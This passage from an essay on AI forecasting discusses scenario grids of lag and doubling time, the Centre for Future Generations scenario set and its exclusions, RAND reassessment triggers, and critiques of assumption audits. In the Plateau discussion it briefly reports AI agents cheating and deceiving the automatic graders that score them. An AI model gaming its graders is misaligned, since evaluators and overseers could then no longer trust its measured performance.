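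Suppose the outcome of interest is a lead of at least sixteenfold. It appears in three cells, all of which have a lag at least four times the doubling time. Neither a long lag nor fast progress is enough alone. A follower eight months behind has a quarter of the leader's horizon if horizons double every four months, and a follower one month behind has half of it even if they double every month.

A larger model usually has no exact rule, so the analyst has to accept an approximate one. Bryant and Lempert judge such rules by coverage, the share of the interesting cases that a rule catches, and density, the share of the cases it catches that are interesting. The rule "a lag of at least four months and a doubling time of at most two" catches four cells, including all three with a sixteenfold lead, so its coverage is 100 per cent and its density is 75 per cent. Requiring a one-month doubling time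 raises density to 100 per cent but lowers coverage to 67 per cent, because the rule then misses the cell with an eight-month lag and a two-month doubling time.

Open-weight models in 2026 are roughly in the cell with a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time. With that doubling time, the lag would have to grow to 16 months to give the leader a sixteenfold lead.

The lag and the doubling time may also change together, because the lag in months shrinks if followers speed up along with the leader. A forecaster who treats the two as independent will therefore predict large leads more often than one who expects followers to speed up.

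Three of the nine cells show a sixteenfold lead, but that share depends on which grid points were chosen, so it can't be read as a one-in-three chance. If every lag from one to eight months and every doubling time from one to four months were equally likely, and the two were independent, the chance of a sixteenfold lead would be about 10 per cent. The count also depends on the threshold, and lowering it to fourfold would add two more cells.

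Scenario discovery can only search among the inputs in the model. This model contains nothing about governments or electricity, so even a million runs would not have revealed the assumption that mattered most in the audit. An analyst should therefore do the audit first and use it to decide what to include in the model.

### Scenarios that vary the trend

Some organisations publish several scenarios in which the trend continues, changes or stops. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether using AI to do AI research leads to rapid progress, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control advanced AI. They therefore vary both trends that most forecasts in this field extend.

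CFG lists the baseline assumptions for each scenario, so readers can check them separately. In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data, AI agents struggle with long tasks and learn to cheat the software that grades them, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest. CFG finished the scenarios in April 2025, and in Plateau progress levels off by late 2026, partly because investment runs short.

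Plateau's assumption about money has failed so far, because the largest American technology companies greatly increased their spending plans for 2026, and scores on Epoch AI's index have not levelled off. Its assumption about cheating has held up better in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader can therefore drop Plateau's dates but keep its concern about agents that deceive automatic graders.

To build the set, CFG's researchers began with 25 factors that could change important decisions and reduced them to nine that were reasonably independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded the combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

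CFG describes four of the exclusions, which together would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. One removes every future in which the United States and China enter an all-out AI race but AI hasn't automated AI research. CFG considers this unrealistic because it doesn't expect governments to give AI such high priority without that kind of progress. This is an assumption about what governments want, like the one that failed in the 1963 forecast, though this one may be right.

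Another exclusion depends on an assumption that CFG doesn't state. CFG defines a "clear front-runner" as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a "narrow" American lead as one of less than a year over China. It argues that both can't be true unless there is an international agreement. Read literally, however, both could be true if the front-runner were Chinese, because the American lead would then be less than zero. CFG's rule therefore discards futures in which a Chinese company is a year ahead and there is no international agreement. This may well be an oversight, and readers can find it because CFG published its rules.

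In a third exclusion, CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for emergency planning, but counting those scenarios to estimate the danger of open models would be misleading.

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues focus more on how governments should use such scenarios. (Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the work.) Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts of very capable AI with the scenarios defence planners use. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for fast AI progress in the same way.

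They also recommend reassessment triggers, which are developments that would make a government reconsider its plans. One is an AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They argue that either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which very capable AI is a long way off. Different policies can respond to different evidence. For instance, help for workers can follow observed changes in the job market, while security measures should follow what AI models can do.

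The trigger about software projects needs a more precise definition. Suppose "several weeks" means at least 80 hours of human work. If a 50 per cent success rate on METR's kind of task is enough, a model with a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 needs one more doubling, which would take until about January 2027 at four months per doubling. If the AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time on a company's own tasks, its horizon starts at about 16 minutes and needs more than eight doublings, which would take until the middle of 2029. Two officials who agreed on the trigger could therefore disagree for more than two years about whether it had been met.

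Most of the evidence for the trigger about automated research is inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues say the leading laboratories are best placed to measure it but may be reluctant to share the results, as Anthropic was with METR's study. A government that wants to rely on this trigger first needs a way to see the data.

### Objections to audits and scenario sets

An audit can't include an event that nobody has thought of, so Dewar promises only to reduce the number of avoidable surprises. But people also fail to prepare for events that someone did think of. Dewar's book begins with American officers meeting in 1940 to consider what might lead to war. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea.

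Outsiders help with both problems. Dewar and colleagues say that people who know the organisation well are essential for finding its assumptions, but that outsiders may be better at imagining how those assumptions could fail. Dewar also recommends showing other people the list and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. Readers then tend to point out something that seems obvious to them, and he reports that some of the most critical assumptions are found this way.

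A longer list is less likely to leave out something important, but it is harder to use. Dewar and colleagues give no maximum, though they say that 2,000 assumptions are clearly too many. They recommend that planners who have to shorten a list rank each item by its importance multiplied by its probability of failing. They are reluctant to do this because it would have removed the disappearance of the Soviet threat from most lists in the early 1980s. A compromise is to act on only a few assumptions and reconsider the others at each review.

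Scenario sets without probabilities have the opposite weakness, because they can make unlikely futures look as important as likely ones. Sarma and colleagues are right that a government should prepare for some unlikely events, but it can't choose which ones without at least a rough idea of how likely they are. Suppose one scenario has a 20 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, while another has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected damage is $2 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second, so the second deserves more preparation even though it is less likely. If the second scenario's probability were 0.1 per cent, its expected damage would be $1 billion, and the first would deserve more preparation.

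Writing scenarios can also distort people's sense of what is likely. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, mentions two experiments by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers what they might face, not to make predictions. That is a fair answer as long as nobody bases probabilities on the scenarios. A forecaster can reduce the risk by writing down a probability before working out a scenario's details.

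There is also little evidence that assumption checks improve forecasts. When Artner and colleagues interviewed American intelligence staff in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured whether structured techniques improved its analysis. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used such techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes, but the sample couldn't show whether they were more accurate. Of two controlled experiments, one found that analysts became much more accurate when they tested hypotheses in a structured way, and the other found little difference. Some studies found that appointing a devil's advocate made people more confident in the view they already held.

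Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works, and suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a much weaker test than the backtests Farmer and Lafond ran on cost trends. A stricter test would be to have some teams audit their forecasts and others not, keep the dated lists of assumptions, and count several years later how many of the failed assumptions each team had identified in advance.
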